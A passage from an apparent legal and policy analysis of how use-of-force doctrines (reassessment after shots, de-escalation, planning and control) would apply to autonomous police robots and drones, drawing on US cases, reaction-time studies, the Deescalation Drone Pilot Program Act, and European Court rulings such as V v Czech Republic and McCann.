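Judge Higginbotham had earlier written that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could consider the whole encounter, but once he could, he found it reasonable and ruled against Barnes's family. He relied on a separate opinion in which four Supreme Court justices had stressed how dangerous traffic stops are and how few safe choices an officer has when a driver pulls away. He concluded that it was reasonable for Felix to step onto the car, to fire, and to fire again because the car had still not stopped. For the second shot, he cited *Plumhoff*, under which officers justified in firing "need not stop shooting until the threat has ended".

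The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, objected that the ruling lets police use deadly force against anyone who flees a traffic stop, however trivial the offence. A human rights court would certainly give flight less weight, as *Kakoulli* shows. The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case in November 2025. In February 2026 the family returned to the Supreme Court with a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which challenges what it calls the "Risk of Flight Rule".

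Officers have fared worse in other cases. In *Margaret Byers v. Gordon Painter* (2026), the Fourth Circuit held that the trial court had been wrong to look only at the moments before the shooting. It then considered all the circumstances and agreed that the officer did not have qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke a clearly established right. In 2024, the Eighth Circuit refused immunity to an officer who fired a launcher at a man named Marks. After *Barnes*, the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, and it refused immunity again, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported. Even in the Fifth Circuit (2025), where *Barnes* arose, a different panel reversed a judgment for an officer who had shot a fleeing man. The full Fifth Circuit (2026) let that decision stand, although eight judges voted to rehear it.

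### When the first shots are lawful and later ones are not

*Barnes* concerns the events before the first shot. The most useful case on what happens after it is Landon Eastep's, part of which his widow has since taken to the Supreme Court as *Eastep v. Carrick* (2026). In January 2022 a state trooper stopped Eastep for walking along an interstate highway in Nashville. Eastep took out a box cutter during a pat-down, and a standoff of about 35 minutes followed, with as many as ten officers pointing guns at him. Then he took two quick steps forward, pulled out of his pocket an object that his widow says was a vape, and aimed it at the officers like a pistol.

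Eight officers opened fire, and Eastep fell within a second. About two seconds later, someone called for a ceasefire. A ninth officer, Brian Murphy, was the farthest away and raised his rifle to his shoulder only when Eastep collapsed. He fired twice about three seconds after the fall, when everyone else had stopped firing and Eastep was lying still with nothing in his hand.

In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, ruled that the eight officers had acted reasonably and that the widow could sue Murphy. It rejected the officers' argument that earlier cases gave them five seconds in which they could keep firing without reassessing the danger. In one of those cases, *Untalan*, an officer's partner wrestled a butcher's knife away from a man, and the officer shot the man a split second later. In another, *Mullins*, a suspect who had just been fighting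 with a lone officer threw his gun over the officer's shoulder, and the officer fired two shots within five seconds. Both officers won because they could reasonably have believed that the threat was still there, not because they fired within a set time.

The ruling is provisional because the court had to accept the widow's account wherever the video did not plainly contradict it, and the court said later evidence might show that Murphy had no time to reassess. Ten shots followed Eastep's fall, and the court avoided a harder problem by declining to "parse the few ticks of the clock" during which the eight kept firing. *Eastep v. Carrick* is therefore good authority that an officer may not start shooting after the danger has passed, but weaker authority on how fast someone already shooting must stop.

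Ritz (2025), in *Romero v. City of Lansing*, dealt with a case closer to that problem. Two officers in Lansing, Michigan, answered a domestic disturbance call in December 2023 and ordered Stephen Romero to the ground. On his knees, he lifted his shirt to show them a holstered gun and reached for it, and they fired. He fell on his stomach, said "I got you" in a breaking voice and reached towards his waist again. They fired again and killed him. The whole shooting lasted less than ten seconds.

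The trial judge thought the circumstances of the two volleys were mostly the same. Judge Ritz disagreed, because by the second volley Romero was wounded and face down, could no longer reach his wife, and would have had to twist his body to aim at the officers. Ritz left the first volley undecided but held that Romero's widow could sue over the second, because the case for deadly force "may decline as a situation progresses". Judge Griffin, dissenting, thought the video showed Romero pulling the gun from his waistband. The officers have asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Romero's family replies in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that he never pointed the gun at the officers.

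The man's hand moved towards the same gun both times. Whether or not the second volley was justified, a machine trained to treat a hand moving to a holster as a threat would have fired twice without evaluating the point on which the judges disagreed. It would have detected each movement but never updated its assessment of the man.

### How quickly officers can stop

People often cannot stop shooting instantly. Bill Lewinski, who directs the Force Science Institute, a police research company, ran four reaction-time experiments with William Hudson and Jennifer Dysterheft on 102 experienced officers in Arizona. Police1, a news site for police, reported that a stopping delay of 0.56 seconds could mean three or four extra rounds. The trainer's blog Active Response Training gives a lower average from Lewinski's work, 0.35 seconds to register that a threat is over and stop. At the blog's rate of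 one round every quarter of a second, that means one or two extra rounds. Officers varied widely, according to Lexipol's *Why So Many Shots Fired?* Some of the 102 stopped at once, while the slowest pulled the trigger six more times over as long as 1.5 seconds.

The shooting analyst Alexander Jason got a similar result in a simpler test, which Police1 also described. Officers stood five feet from a target, drew at a buzzer and fired as fast as they could until two bright lights signaled them to stop. Sixty-nine percent fired at least one extra shot, including 17% who fired two and 8% who fired three.

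Starting to shoot takes about as long as stopping. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police cadets, cites an experiment in which officers already aiming at a suspect took 0.38 seconds to fire after he began to raise his gun.

These figures probably understate how long officers take to stop. Everyone in Jason's test knew that a light would come on and what it meant, whereas an officer in a corridor has to work out that a hand is now empty. However, Lewinski's findings are useful to people who benefit from evidence of long delays. Police Magazine reported that he has explained them to investigators, juries and judges on behalf of officers under legal scrutiny, and that his work has kept some of them out of prison. Jason's numbers support the basic finding, so I would not dismiss it, but the exact delay is uncertain.

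Murphy's three seconds seem long compared with these measurements. They are twice the slowest stop in the Arizona tests, and he was not already firing. Most of the ten shots after Eastep fell are easier to explain. Eight officers were already firing, and based on Jason's test, each would fire about one extra round, although the video does not show which officers fired after the fall.

### The dropped knife

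A machine has a reaction delay too, and its designers can measure each part of it. In an example with invented figures, the man in the corridor is two metres from the nurse with his knife raised, and she has no door to close. An autonomous robot stands four metres from him. Its electric-shock device fires two darts at 50 metres a second and then runs a current through them for five seconds. The robot needs 0.10 seconds to turn the scene into a usable image, 0.15 seconds to decide what to do and 0.05 seconds to work the trigger or the off switch. Its total reaction delay is 0.30 seconds, a little less than the lower of the two averages for officers.

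In the timeline, zero is the moment when the knife leaves the man's hand.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.35 | The camera captures the man lunging with the knife |
| −0.25 | The image of the lunge is ready |
| −0.10 | The computer orders the device to fire |
| −0.05 | The darts leave the device |
| 0.00 | The man lets go of the knife |
| 0.03 | The darts hit him and the current starts |
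| 0.10 | The image of his open hand is ready |
| 0.25 | The computer orders the current off |
| 0.30 | The current stops, if the device has an off switch |
| 0.45 | The knife lands on the floor |
| 5.03 | The current stops, if the device has no off switch |

The robot was justified in firing because the man was about to stab the nurse and nothing milder was likely to stop him in time. When the darts hit him, he no longer held the knife, so the force had become unnecessary. But once fired, the darts could not be stopped, and neither could the current up to 0.30 seconds. A court that followed *Untalan* would probably excuse both, because they came so soon that even a careful officer could still have been acting on what he last saw.

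That excuse no longer applies after 0.30 seconds. If the current continues to 5.03 seconds, the man receives 4.73 seconds of unjustified shock. The device's fixed five-second discharge is no defence, because somebody chose to give the robot that device. A second discharge would be just as unlawful. The robot may still order him to step back, and it may drive between him and the knife, which has landed near his feet. If he grabs the knife and turns on the nurse again, force may become necessary again.

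The robot took 0.30 seconds to react and the darts took 0.08 seconds to reach the man, so he could have avoided them only by dropping the knife at least 0.38 seconds before they reached him. A faster computer would shorten that period but could not eliminate it.

#### Checking without learning anything

A robot can check very often and still fail to reassess. Say that it keeps a threat score between 0 and 1, takes 30 images a second and stops using force when the score drops below 0.5. After each image it calculates a new score:

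new score = (1 − *w*) × old score + *w* × threat visible in the latest image

The weight *w* determines how much the latest image counts. Suppose the score is 1 when the knife falls and every later image shows no threat. With *w* at 0.05, the score drops below 0.5 after 14 images, or just under half a second. With *w* at 0.01, it takes 69 images, or 2.3 seconds. With *w* at 0, the score never drops, and the robot keeps shocking an unarmed man even though its log would show 30 checks a second.

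If *w* is very high, a single blurred image that hides the knife may cause the robot to stop protecting the nurse while the man is still attacking her. Even with a faster camera, the designers have to choose how much new evidence should change the robot's assessment. Training can also make a robot resistant to new evidence, even if nobody sets a value for *w*.

#### Force that nobody can recall

Some kinds of force can be stopped partway, such as a robot's grip or the current from a shock device with an off switch. A bullet cannot be stopped once fired, and pepper spray keeps burning a person's eyes and lungs long after the spraying stops. With these weapons, the last useful check comes before firing or spraying. Afterwards the police can only limit the damage, for instance by getting medical help to the injured person quickly, as Principle 5 of the Basic Principles requires.

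A drone sent to ram someone can be called off in flight, but not as late as an officer can hold back a baton. The drones in the Florida schools can reportedly fly indoors at 50 miles an hour, or about 22 metres a second. If one could brake as hard as a car in an emergency, it would need about 25 metres to stop, plus another eight if the pilot took 0.35 seconds to react. If a boy threw down his gun when the drone was 20 metres away, an officer with a baton would have time to hold back, but the drone would still hit the boy unless it had room to swerve.

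## De-escalation: what the duty is and whether a machine can perform it

De-escalation, the duty to lower the risk of violence, is less clearly defined than necessity or reassessment. Legislators and researchers use the word in several senses, and a machine could be good at de-escalation in one sense but useless at it in the others.

### Four meanings

In most police training, de-escalation means using talk, time and distance to avoid force. An officer might lower her voice, ask a man what has upset him, back away behind a parked car and wait for a colleague who knows his family.

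De-escalation can also mean reducing force as resistance falls. For example, an officer holding a man's arm loosens her grip as he stops pulling. Continuous reassessment includes this kind of reduction, and a robot that could reliably stop using force could do it without speaking.

Some legislators use "de-escalation" to mean substituting a less-lethal weapon for a gun. Whether a less-lethal weapon lowers the level of force depends on what the officers would have done without it. An electric shock is a great improvement if they would have shot the person, but an escalation if they would have kept talking to him.

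Finally, people say that an encounter de-escalated when it ended more calmly than it began. This can happen through luck or fear, whatever the officer did, and an officer can do everything well and still be attacked. A court would look mainly at the officer's conduct, while someone evaluating a training course or a machine would also want to know how the encounters ended.

### The "de-escalation" drone

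The *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025), a bill now before the U.S. Congress, shows how much these meanings can differ. Representative Troy Nehls of Texas introduced it in May 2025 with ten colleagues. It would give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, two months to set up a pilot programme on "nonlethal deescalation unmanned aircraft" for police responding to active shooters.

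The bill defines a de-escalation aircraft but does not define de-escalation. The aircraft must be a drone operated by police, and it must carry at least one "nonlethal weapon", meaning a device designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or property immediately while minimising deaths and permanent injuries. Speakers, cameras and strobe lights are optional. A drone with a taser and no speaker would therefore qualify, but an unarmed drone that let a negotiator talk to a gunman would not.

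The bill also reaffirms a 2018 ban on drones with dangerous weapons. Yet it allows the new aircraft to carry devices that may count as dangerous weapons under the federal criminal code, whose definition covers anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury. A "nonlethal" device is designed not to kill, but it might still kill someone.

The programme leaves almost no room for talk or negotiation, because it covers only people who are killing or trying to kill others and who would remain a threat without "an immediate use of force". The FAA would have to assess the benefit of keeping officers farther from a gunman. Distance does give officers time, but the drone itself would be flying towards him. The bill has no provision for reducing force if, for example, the gunman drops his weapon, though the training and safety protocols it requires could cover this.

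The remaining argument, that the drone could substitute for a gun, is fairly good. Police may already shoot someone who is killing people, and a shock that reliably stopped him would do much less harm than a bullet. That is a reason to call the drone less lethal than a gun, but it has little to do with calming anyone.

Two omissions in the bill matter more than the name. The bill requires police to operate the drone but does not require a person to approve each use of its weapon. The drafters probably had a remote pilot in mind, since they refer to "operators", but a drone that aimed and fired by itself might fit the definition. The bill also does not require the pilot program to succeed before the FAA starts writing rules for approving these drones. The FAA must start within 60 days of reporting on the program, though it could still refuse to approve particular drones.

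#### Supporters, critics and status

Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced a nearly identical bill, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026*, in April 2026. His office gave the taser as an example of what the drones might carry, and argued that the drones would protect officers, hostages, bystanders and even the suspect. It also suggested using them in hostage situations. But the bill would cover a hostage-taker only if he was actively killing people or trying to. A siege in which he is doing neither is the classic case for patient negotiation.

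Two other descriptions make the drones sound gentler than they are and would not lead a reader to expect a weapon. The National Police Association, a non-profit that campaigns for police, endorsed the House bill. According to The Droning Company's *National Police Association Endorses the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act* (2026), the drones would contain "only nonlethal devices like cameras and sensors". Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress, summarises the Senate bill as a test of small drones "for calming tense situations".

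The most relevant criticism is EFF's objection to an earlier product. In 2022 Axon, which sells the Taser, proposed a remote-controlled drone armed with one as an answer to school shootings. EFF objected that a person might not hear the drone's commands, or might be confused by a robot floating in front of them. It also predicted that police would end up using such drones against vandals and petty thieves. Axon's ethics board voted against the project, but one of EFF's lawyers sat on that board, so the two objections were not entirely independent. Axon paused development after a public backlash, as EFF recounted in June 2026.

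The prediction about petty thieves is hard to test in advance, and the bill is narrowly limited to active shooters. The point about hearing commands applies even if police respect that limit. A gunman in a school corridor with an alarm ringing may not understand an order to surrender from a small drone with noisy rotors.

Neither bill has got far. The House version went to the Subcommittee on Aviation, according to the legislative tracking page *US SB4309* (LegiScan, 2026), and the last recorded action on the Senate version is its referral to the Commerce Committee. Both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027. Nehls had earlier proposed something similar, an amendment to another aviation bill that would have set up research on "non-lethal de-escalation" drones.

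### How far the law requires de-escalation

Neither the Covenant nor the European Convention mentions de-escalation. The duty comes from the requirement that force be necessary, which it is not if talking would have worked. Several non-binding UN texts spell this out. The Basic Principles put non-violent means first, and Principle 20 calls for police training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. General Comment 37 says that officers policing an assembly should try to de-escalate situations that might turn violent.

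The UN human rights office (OHCHR)'s *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) is more specific about electric-shock weapons. Behaviour that looks aggressive may come from a mental health problem, deafness, poor sight, a learning difficulty or a language barrier. Agencies should therefore train and equip officers who are likely to meet such people to recognise these causes and, if possible, de-escalate.

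Several American states have put the duty into statute. Colorado requires officers to use non-violent means, when possible, before physical force. Washington requires them, when possible, to use the available and appropriate de-escalation tactics, such as verbal persuasion, slowing the situation down and creating distance. California requires each police agency to have a policy that officers use de-escalation techniques when feasible. Words such as "possible" and "feasible" leave officers considerable discretion. Still, these laws are about avoiding force, and a department could not comply with Washington's merely by replacing guns with tasers.

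The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee (CPT) inspects prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals. Its standards allow electric-shock weapons only against a real and immediate threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder methods, such as negotiation and manual control, have failed or are impracticable. The CPT also warns that someone who is delirious or intoxicated may not understand a warning about the weapon and may become more agitated on hearing it. A machine that repeated every ignored warning more loudly could make such a person more dangerous.

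These standards are not binding either, but the European Court of Human Rights has used them to interpret the right to life, most importantly in a case about a psychiatric patient.

### V v Czech Republic

The European Court of Human Rights' *V v. the Czech Republic* (2023) concerned P.Z., a 30-year-old man who had paranoid schizophrenia and high blood pressure and weighed 127 kilograms. One evening in November 2015, his family called for help because he was threatening them. He was calm by the time he reached the psychiatric clinic in Olomouc, and he agreed to take medication. According to the government, staff put him in an ordinary room because the intensive care rooms were full.

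At about four in the morning he grew restless, and nurses began preparing a room with a metal door and a bed with restraints. He argued with the staff, smashed a washbasin and several doors, and fought an orderly for a fire hose. The staff said he tried to strangle the orderly with it. He then tore down ceiling tiles and sprayed water on electrical wires. Two security guards could not control him.

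Four police officers arrived at about 5 a.m. and spoke only briefly to the staff. Two of them held up a mattress as a shield, told him to stop and forced him face down in a corridor a little over two metres wide. They could not get his hands behind his back. Another officer shocked him with a taser three times, for eight, eleven and ten seconds. A nurse injected him with sedatives at 5.05 a.m., and when the officers turned him over he had no pulse.

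Medical experts found that he died of an irregular heartbeat but could not determine what caused it. The shocks, his medication, stress, natural causes and a previously unknown abnormality in the blood vessels of his heart may each have contributed.

#### What the officers could have done

The Czech ombudsman, who investigated the death, thought the orderly and doctor were already out of danger when the police came in, and that P.Z. was not moving towards anyone. She suggested the officers could have shut off the water and perhaps begun to negotiate from behind the mattress. In her account, P.Z. started spraying the wires when he saw them.

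The government replied that the water main was outside the building, that staff had no access to the switchboards, and that cutting the power would have left everyone in the dark. This is a serious answer because waiting is a good tactic only while it is reasonably safe, and water on live wires can kill people who are nowhere near the patient. The ombudsman could not say with certainty whether the danger had been real, and accepted that it might justify ending the struggle as fast as possible.

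The government also argued that the taser was the milder choice, because without it the officers could lawfully have used a weapon. The Court pointed out that P.Z. was already on the ground, where he posed less of a threat, and doubted that the shocks were absolutely necessary. It did not compare the taser with a gun.

Tasers also fail fairly often. The judgment quotes an Amnesty International paper that describes an Austrian study of 111 discharges, of which 17 had no effect and another 19 worked only after several attempts. Anyone who counts on a taser to replace a gun needs a plan for when it fails, and firing it again, as the officer did in Olomouc, is dangerous.

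#### What the Court decided

The Court found, by five votes to two, that the Czech Republic had violated P.Z.'s right to life. It found that the clinic had shown no strategy for avoiding restraint, and there was no sign that anyone had tried to de-escalate. The clinic's staff did not appear to have told the police about P.Z.'s condition or the risks to his health. The officers held him in a position that can suffocate people. Czech rules on tasers were too general and included no provisions for psychiatric patients, and the authorities had refused to create special training on dealing with people with mental disabilities. The Court had held in earlier cases, including *Tekin and Arslan v. Belgium*, that such work "clearly requires special training". It also found unanimously that the investigation had been inadequate.

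The Court said in *V* that police intervening in a psychiatric institution should act "in such a way as to calm and de-escalate conflictual situations". This comes close to a legal duty to de-escalate, but the officers' failure to talk to P.Z. was not the Court's reason for finding a violation. The sentence concerns psychiatric hospitals and comes from a discussion of the rules and training the state should have had in place. *V* is therefore strong authority that a state must prepare its police to deal with vulnerable people, but weaker authority that an officer breaks the law whenever he skips a conversation that might have helped.

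Judge Gnatovskyy agreed with the result but thought that police should be allowed to use tasers on psychiatric patients only when they could use firearms, that is, when nothing else would save someone from death or serious injury. Judge Elósegui dissented on the main finding. She thought that nobody could have foreseen how quickly the situation would deteriorate, and that the officers had tried milder measures before the taser. In a passage reproduced by Lexploria, she also argued that a state is responsible only if its officers could reasonably have known that the person was vulnerable and needed particular care.

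The majority answered that they should have known from the setting, because a patient on an acute psychiatric ward is very likely to be ill and medicated, even if nobody mentions it. A machine could apply that reasoning if its designers gave it the location as an input and trained it to be more cautious there. It would have more trouble with facts that only the nurses knew, such as his blood pressure and the drugs he had taken the night before, because a camera alone would have shown only a very large man swinging a hose.

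### Whether training officers works

*V* assumes that officers can learn to de-escalate, and reasonable evidence supports this. In Louisville, Kentucky, Engel and colleagues (2022) evaluated ICAT, a course from the Police Executive Research Forum that combines communication with tactics such as keeping a safe distance. Patrol divisions took the course at different times, so the researchers could compare trained divisions with those not yet trained. After training, uses of force fell by 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%.

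Every division is eventually trained in this design, so the estimate depends on separating the course's effect from other changes in the city over the same period. The counts of force also come from officers' own reports. If the course led officers to report less of the force they used, the figures would overstate its effect, but injuries also fell, so a change in reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

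A randomised trial in Tempe, Arizona, had a more mixed result. Michael White, the criminologist who commented on the San Francisco robots, and his colleagues compared squads that took a custom-made course with squads that did not. The trained officers used force about as often as the others, but the people they used it on were 58% less likely to be injured. The course failed if de-escalation means avoiding force, but it may have worked well if the term means using less force when officers do use it.

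In the largest of the three trials, held in Chicago and reported in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah randomly assigned 2,070 officers to a new course or a comparison group. The course taught officers to notice when they had jumped to a conclusion and to consider other readings of a situation, rather than teaching them what to say. For example, a driver who will not show his hands may be hiding a gun, may be frightened, or may not have understood. In laboratory tests, trained officers looked at more of the evidence and thought of more explanations for a person's behaviour. On the street, they used non-lethal force 23% less and made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, without doing less police work overall. They were also less likely to be injured.

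I find the Chicago result the most useful for thinking about machines because it suggests that some unnecessary force begins with misreading a situation. The robot in the last section kept a single threat score, which would be the same for a man equally likely to be an attacker or deaf as for one equally likely to be an attacker or in a psychotic episode. A written sign might be enough if the first man is deaf, but the second, if he is psychotic, needs quiet, space and probably a nurse. A machine that kept track of several explanations could choose an action that would help tell them apart. Nobody has shown that this would reduce force by machines as it did with officers, but engineers could test it.

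### Machines that talk to people in conflict

Human Rights Watch has argued that machines cannot defuse a situation. Experiments have not settled the question, because the published studies cover easier problems and none seems to have tested whether a machine alone can calm an armed or violent person.

Research on security robots has mostly measured opinions. Gallimore and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 people online a video of an autonomous guard robot that used a non-lethal device on one of three visitors. The researchers made it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did. But the viewers were in no danger, so their trust is weak evidence of what the visitor would have done next.

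Language models have had some success with angry conversations between people. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, a model offered one person more polite or understanding ways to phrase a message before sending it. Their partners reported better conversations, though neither side's views on gun control changed. A person decided whether to send each message, so the model never dealt with the other person directly.

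Models can also play the angry person. In *Rehearsal* (Shaikh et al., 2024), people practised arguments with a simulated opponent and then faced a real person in a staged conflict. Compared with people who had only studied the theory, they used 67% fewer confrontational tactics and about twice as many cooperative ones. This is early evidence, since the study had only 40 participants and involved no danger, but it points to a use of AI that raises few of the legal problems discussed here, because the machine only trains the officer, who still does the talking.

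#### Why persuasion is not enough

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that conversational AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Principle 20 lists persuasion among the skills that police should learn, but these results do not establish that such a system would be good at talking people down.

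It might be, but the study does not show it. Someone deciding whether to give to charity can follow an argument and has nothing to fear from the speaker. P.Z. was psychotic and struggling with the staff around him, so a better argument might not have reached him. Calming someone in that state often depends on listening, keeping quiet and not crowding him, and a speaker can win a contest in changing minds without doing any of these.

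Negotiators also make promises. An officer can tell a man that she will step back if he puts the knife on the floor, and then step back. A machine can make the same promise, but it works only if he believes that the machine will keep it and that the officers behind the machine will too. He will find that harder to believe if the machine is pointing a taser at him.

The most important difference is in the cost of failure. A canvasser who annoys one person in ten loses a few donations, whereas a negotiator who enrages one person in ten may get somebody killed. Suppose that in each minute of a standoff there is a chance *q* that the person calms down and a chance *r* that he attacks, and that the police wait until one or the other happens. If both chances stay constant, the probability of a calm ending is

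*q* / (*q* + *r*)

In an invented example, an officer calms people at a rate of 5% a minute and faces a 0.2% chance of attack each minute. About 96% of her standoffs end calmly. A more persuasive machine calms people at 8% a minute but also unsettles some of them, which raises the chance of attack to 1% each minute. Only 89% of its standoffs end calmly, so it faces almost three times as many attacks as the officer. The persuasion study gives some reason to expect a high calming rate with cooperative listeners, but it did not measure the attack rate, and nobody knows how either rate changes when the listener is terrified or holding a knife.

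By the same formula, a robot might have an advantage because it has no life to protect and can stay in a doorway for hours. If it keeps other people out of reach, *r* can be very low, and even a negotiator who makes slow progress will usually succeed. The robot could relay a human negotiator's voice, which would avoid the hardest part of the problem. It would have helped less in Olomouc, because the water was already running onto the wires.

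## Planning and control: what the courts examine beyond the moment of force

The police who entered the clinic in Olomouc had no special training for psychiatric patients and knew almost nothing about the man they were about to restrain. Other people's decisions had left them in that position, and the European Court held the state responsible. Lawyers use the term "planning and control" for the decisions made beforehand and higher up the chain of command, including those about intelligence, orders, training, equipment and supervision. If a learned policy ever uses force without human authorisation, nearly everything a court could criticise will be a decision of this kind.

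The doctrine comes from *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the first case about a killing by security forces to reach the European Court of Human Rights.

### Gibraltar, March 1988

By early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, was planning an attack in Gibraltar. They expected a car bomb at a changing-of-the-guard ceremony on 8 March. The Gibraltar police were in charge, and the British government sent soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS), an elite army unit, to help arrest the suspects.

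Around midnight on 5 March, officials briefed the soldiers. The officials expected three attackers, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, to bring in the bomb hidden in a car. They thought the three were unlikely to park an empty "blocking" car first to reserve the space. The soldiers came away believing that the bomb would be a "button job", which any of the three could set off by radio and probably would if challenged. Police witnesses also remembered talk of a timer, but the soldiers did not.

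Savage arrived on Sunday, two days early. He parked a white Renault in the square where the guard assembled, fiddled with something between the seats and walked away. Nobody identified him until about 2 p.m. McCann and Farrell crossed the border on foot half an hour later, and by 3 p.m. all three had met and looked at the car. A bomb-disposal adviser, Soldier G, then examined the Renault from the outside for less than two minutes. He noticed a rusty aerial on a fairly new car and reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule one out.

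At 3.40 p.m. the police commissioner handed control to the soldiers. Four of them, in plain clothes, followed the suspects, who had split up. By coincidence, a patrol car stuck in traffic turned on its siren, and two police officers thought McCann and Farrell reacted to the sound. Soldier A said that McCann's hand moved suddenly across his body and that Farrell grabbed for her handbag. Soldiers A and B shot them both. Seconds later the other two soldiers shot Savage, who had spun round and moved his arm towards his jacket pocket.

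Sixteen bullets hit Savage, eight hit Farrell and five hit McCann. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the Renault. But they had been planning an attack, and their explosives later turned up in Spain.

### Why the Court faulted the operation but not the soldiers

The families argued that the government had planned to kill the three, but the Court found no evidence of a plot. It also accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to prevent an explosion, so their decision to fire did not violate Article 2. The Court then held, by ten votes to nine, that the authorities had failed to plan and control the operation so as to minimise the use of lethal force "to the greatest extent possible".

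The majority first considered the authorities' decision to let the suspects into Gibraltar, even though they had photographs of the suspects, a surveillance team at the crossing and an arrest group nearby. The government said it might not have had enough evidence to hold them, and that releasing them would have let them try again. The Court replied that the danger to the people of Gibraltar, the basis of the government's whole case, outweighed the risk of a failed prosecution.

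It also found that officials had passed on "a series of working hypotheses" to the soldiers "as certainties". The attack was not due until Tuesday, so the suspects might have been on a reconnaissance trip, but officials hardly considered this. One expert said that a transmitter of the expected type normally needed three switches, not one button. Soldier G suspected that there was a bomb, but the others were told this as fact. Soldier A said he believed "100 per cent" that there was a bomb, and Soldier D did not recall anyone telling him there might not be one.

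The guesses also depended on each other. A hand movement could cause an explosion only if the car contained a bomb, the bomb was radio-controlled, that suspect was carrying the transmitter, the transmitter was ready and within range, and the suspect was willing to use it. If each of these five conditions was 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The figures are invented, but they show that several guesses can each be reasonable even when they are unlikely to all be true.

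The soldiers had been trained to keep shooting, once they opened fire, until the suspect was dead, which made any mistake worse. The Court held that the authorities therefore had to take "the greatest of care" over the information they gave them. It also criticised the training, because it was not clear that the soldiers had been taught to consider whether wounding a suspect might be enough. Their "reflex action" lacked the caution expected of law enforcement in a democracy.

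The soldiers' written rules of engagement let them fire only if there was no other way to save a life, and the Court thought that these rules carefully reflected the Convention.

### The dissenters' case

The nine dissenting judges, including the Court's president, agreed that the soldiers had not violated Article 2, and they thought the operation had been reasonable too. A Gibraltar inquest jury had earlier returned verdicts of lawful killing by nine votes to two, and the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before the Court did, had found no violation by eleven votes to six.

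The dissenters objected mainly to the use of hindsight. They thought a court should fault a decision only if another course was preferable given what people knew at the time. The authorities had to act on incomplete information, and the suspects had done their best to conceal the rest. An army officer had testified that, according to intelligence, the IRA had already finished its reconnaissance. The dissenters argued that the soldiers would have had to respond in the same way whether the bomb was suspected or confirmed, because the risk was so grave and a wounded suspect might still have pressed the button.

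The dissenters also rejected the majority's view that the briefing had made lethal force "almost unavoidable". They saw "every possibility" of an arrest without a shot had it not been for the siren and the movements that followed. There was evidence that the SAS had arrested terrorists in the great majority of its earlier operations.

It is fair to object that part of the majority's reasoning relies on hindsight. Savage's car was in the square almost two hours before the other two walked across the border, so arresting them there would have left the supposed bomb in place, although the police might also have caught Savage if they had checked every passport. But the objection does not excuse the report about the car, because Soldier G knew on the day that he had only a suspicion. The dissenters answer that the soldiers would have fired anyway, which is a serious point if there was even a one-in-three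 chance of a massacre. Still, a soldier who knew that the bomb was doubtful would have had more reason to wonder whether a woman clutching her handbag was merely startled.

### Operations that passed

Two years later, in *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus* (1997), the Court considered a police hostage rescue. Lefteris Andronicou had shut himself in his flat on Christmas Eve 1993 with a shotgun and his fiancée, Elsie Constantinou, who shouted that he was going to shoot her. The police negotiated for most of the day. Andronicou told his doctor that he had left money for his sister, and told a senior officer to come for Constantinou at five past midnight. The police concluded that he would kill her and then himself at midnight. The order to storm the flat came at 11.40 p.m., according to case documents on Lexploria. Andronicou opened fire as officers with machine guns came in, and the couple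 died in the shooting.

The Court found no violation, by five votes to four. The police had negotiated for hours, senior officials had thought carefully about the raid, and the officers had orders to fire only if Constantinou's life or their own was in danger. But the officer who did much of the negotiating had never handled such a case before, and a crowd had gathered around the flat. A dissenting opinion, also on Lexploria, objects to the use of machine guns in a small confined space and says that at least 25 bullets hit Andronicou, who had collapsed after the first few. The Commission had found a violation, according to *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus* (Loucaides, 1996), a separate opinion by one of its members.

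The vote was almost as close as in *McCann*, but the officers had much stronger grounds for their belief. They knew that Andronicou had a gun, and he fired it at them, whereas the soldiers in Gibraltar relied on what officials had told them.

*Huohvanainen v. Finland* (2007) gives the fullest picture of the planning the Court will accept. In November 1994 a man identified as J. threatened a taxi driver with a gun, took the car and shut himself in a house on an island. The police evacuated the island and asked J.'s family and psychiatrists about him. Under graded instructions, officers were to give him orders if he came out, and use a dog if necessary. If he was armed, they could shoot at his legs, but only as a last resort.

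J. shot at the police more than a hundred times over two days. Officers tried phone calls, faxes, a megaphone and tear gas. When the house caught fire and he seemed to be preparing to escape, the inspector in overall charge authorised a shot at his leg, which did not stop him. Half an hour later he crawled out of the burning house with two guns. Two officers in an armoured vehicle six metres away aimed at his shoulder and arm, but he was crouching, and they hit him in the head.

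J.'s brother argued that the officers were safe in their vehicle and that J.'s guns were pointing inwards. The Court accepted that the officers honestly feared for unprotected colleagues outside. It found no violation because senior officers had stayed in control throughout and had made persuasion their priority.

Some attacks are harder to plan for. In *Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011), rioters at the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa surrounded a jeep carrying carabinieri, Italian military police. A young officer inside, injured and suffering from tear gas, shot dead Carlo Giuliani, who had picked up a fire extinguisher. The Grand Chamber, the Court's panel of 17 judges for its most important cases, voted ten to seven that the planning was not at fault. Unlike the authorities in *McCann*, the Italian police could not have predicted an attack at that place and time.

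### Bad rules on firearms

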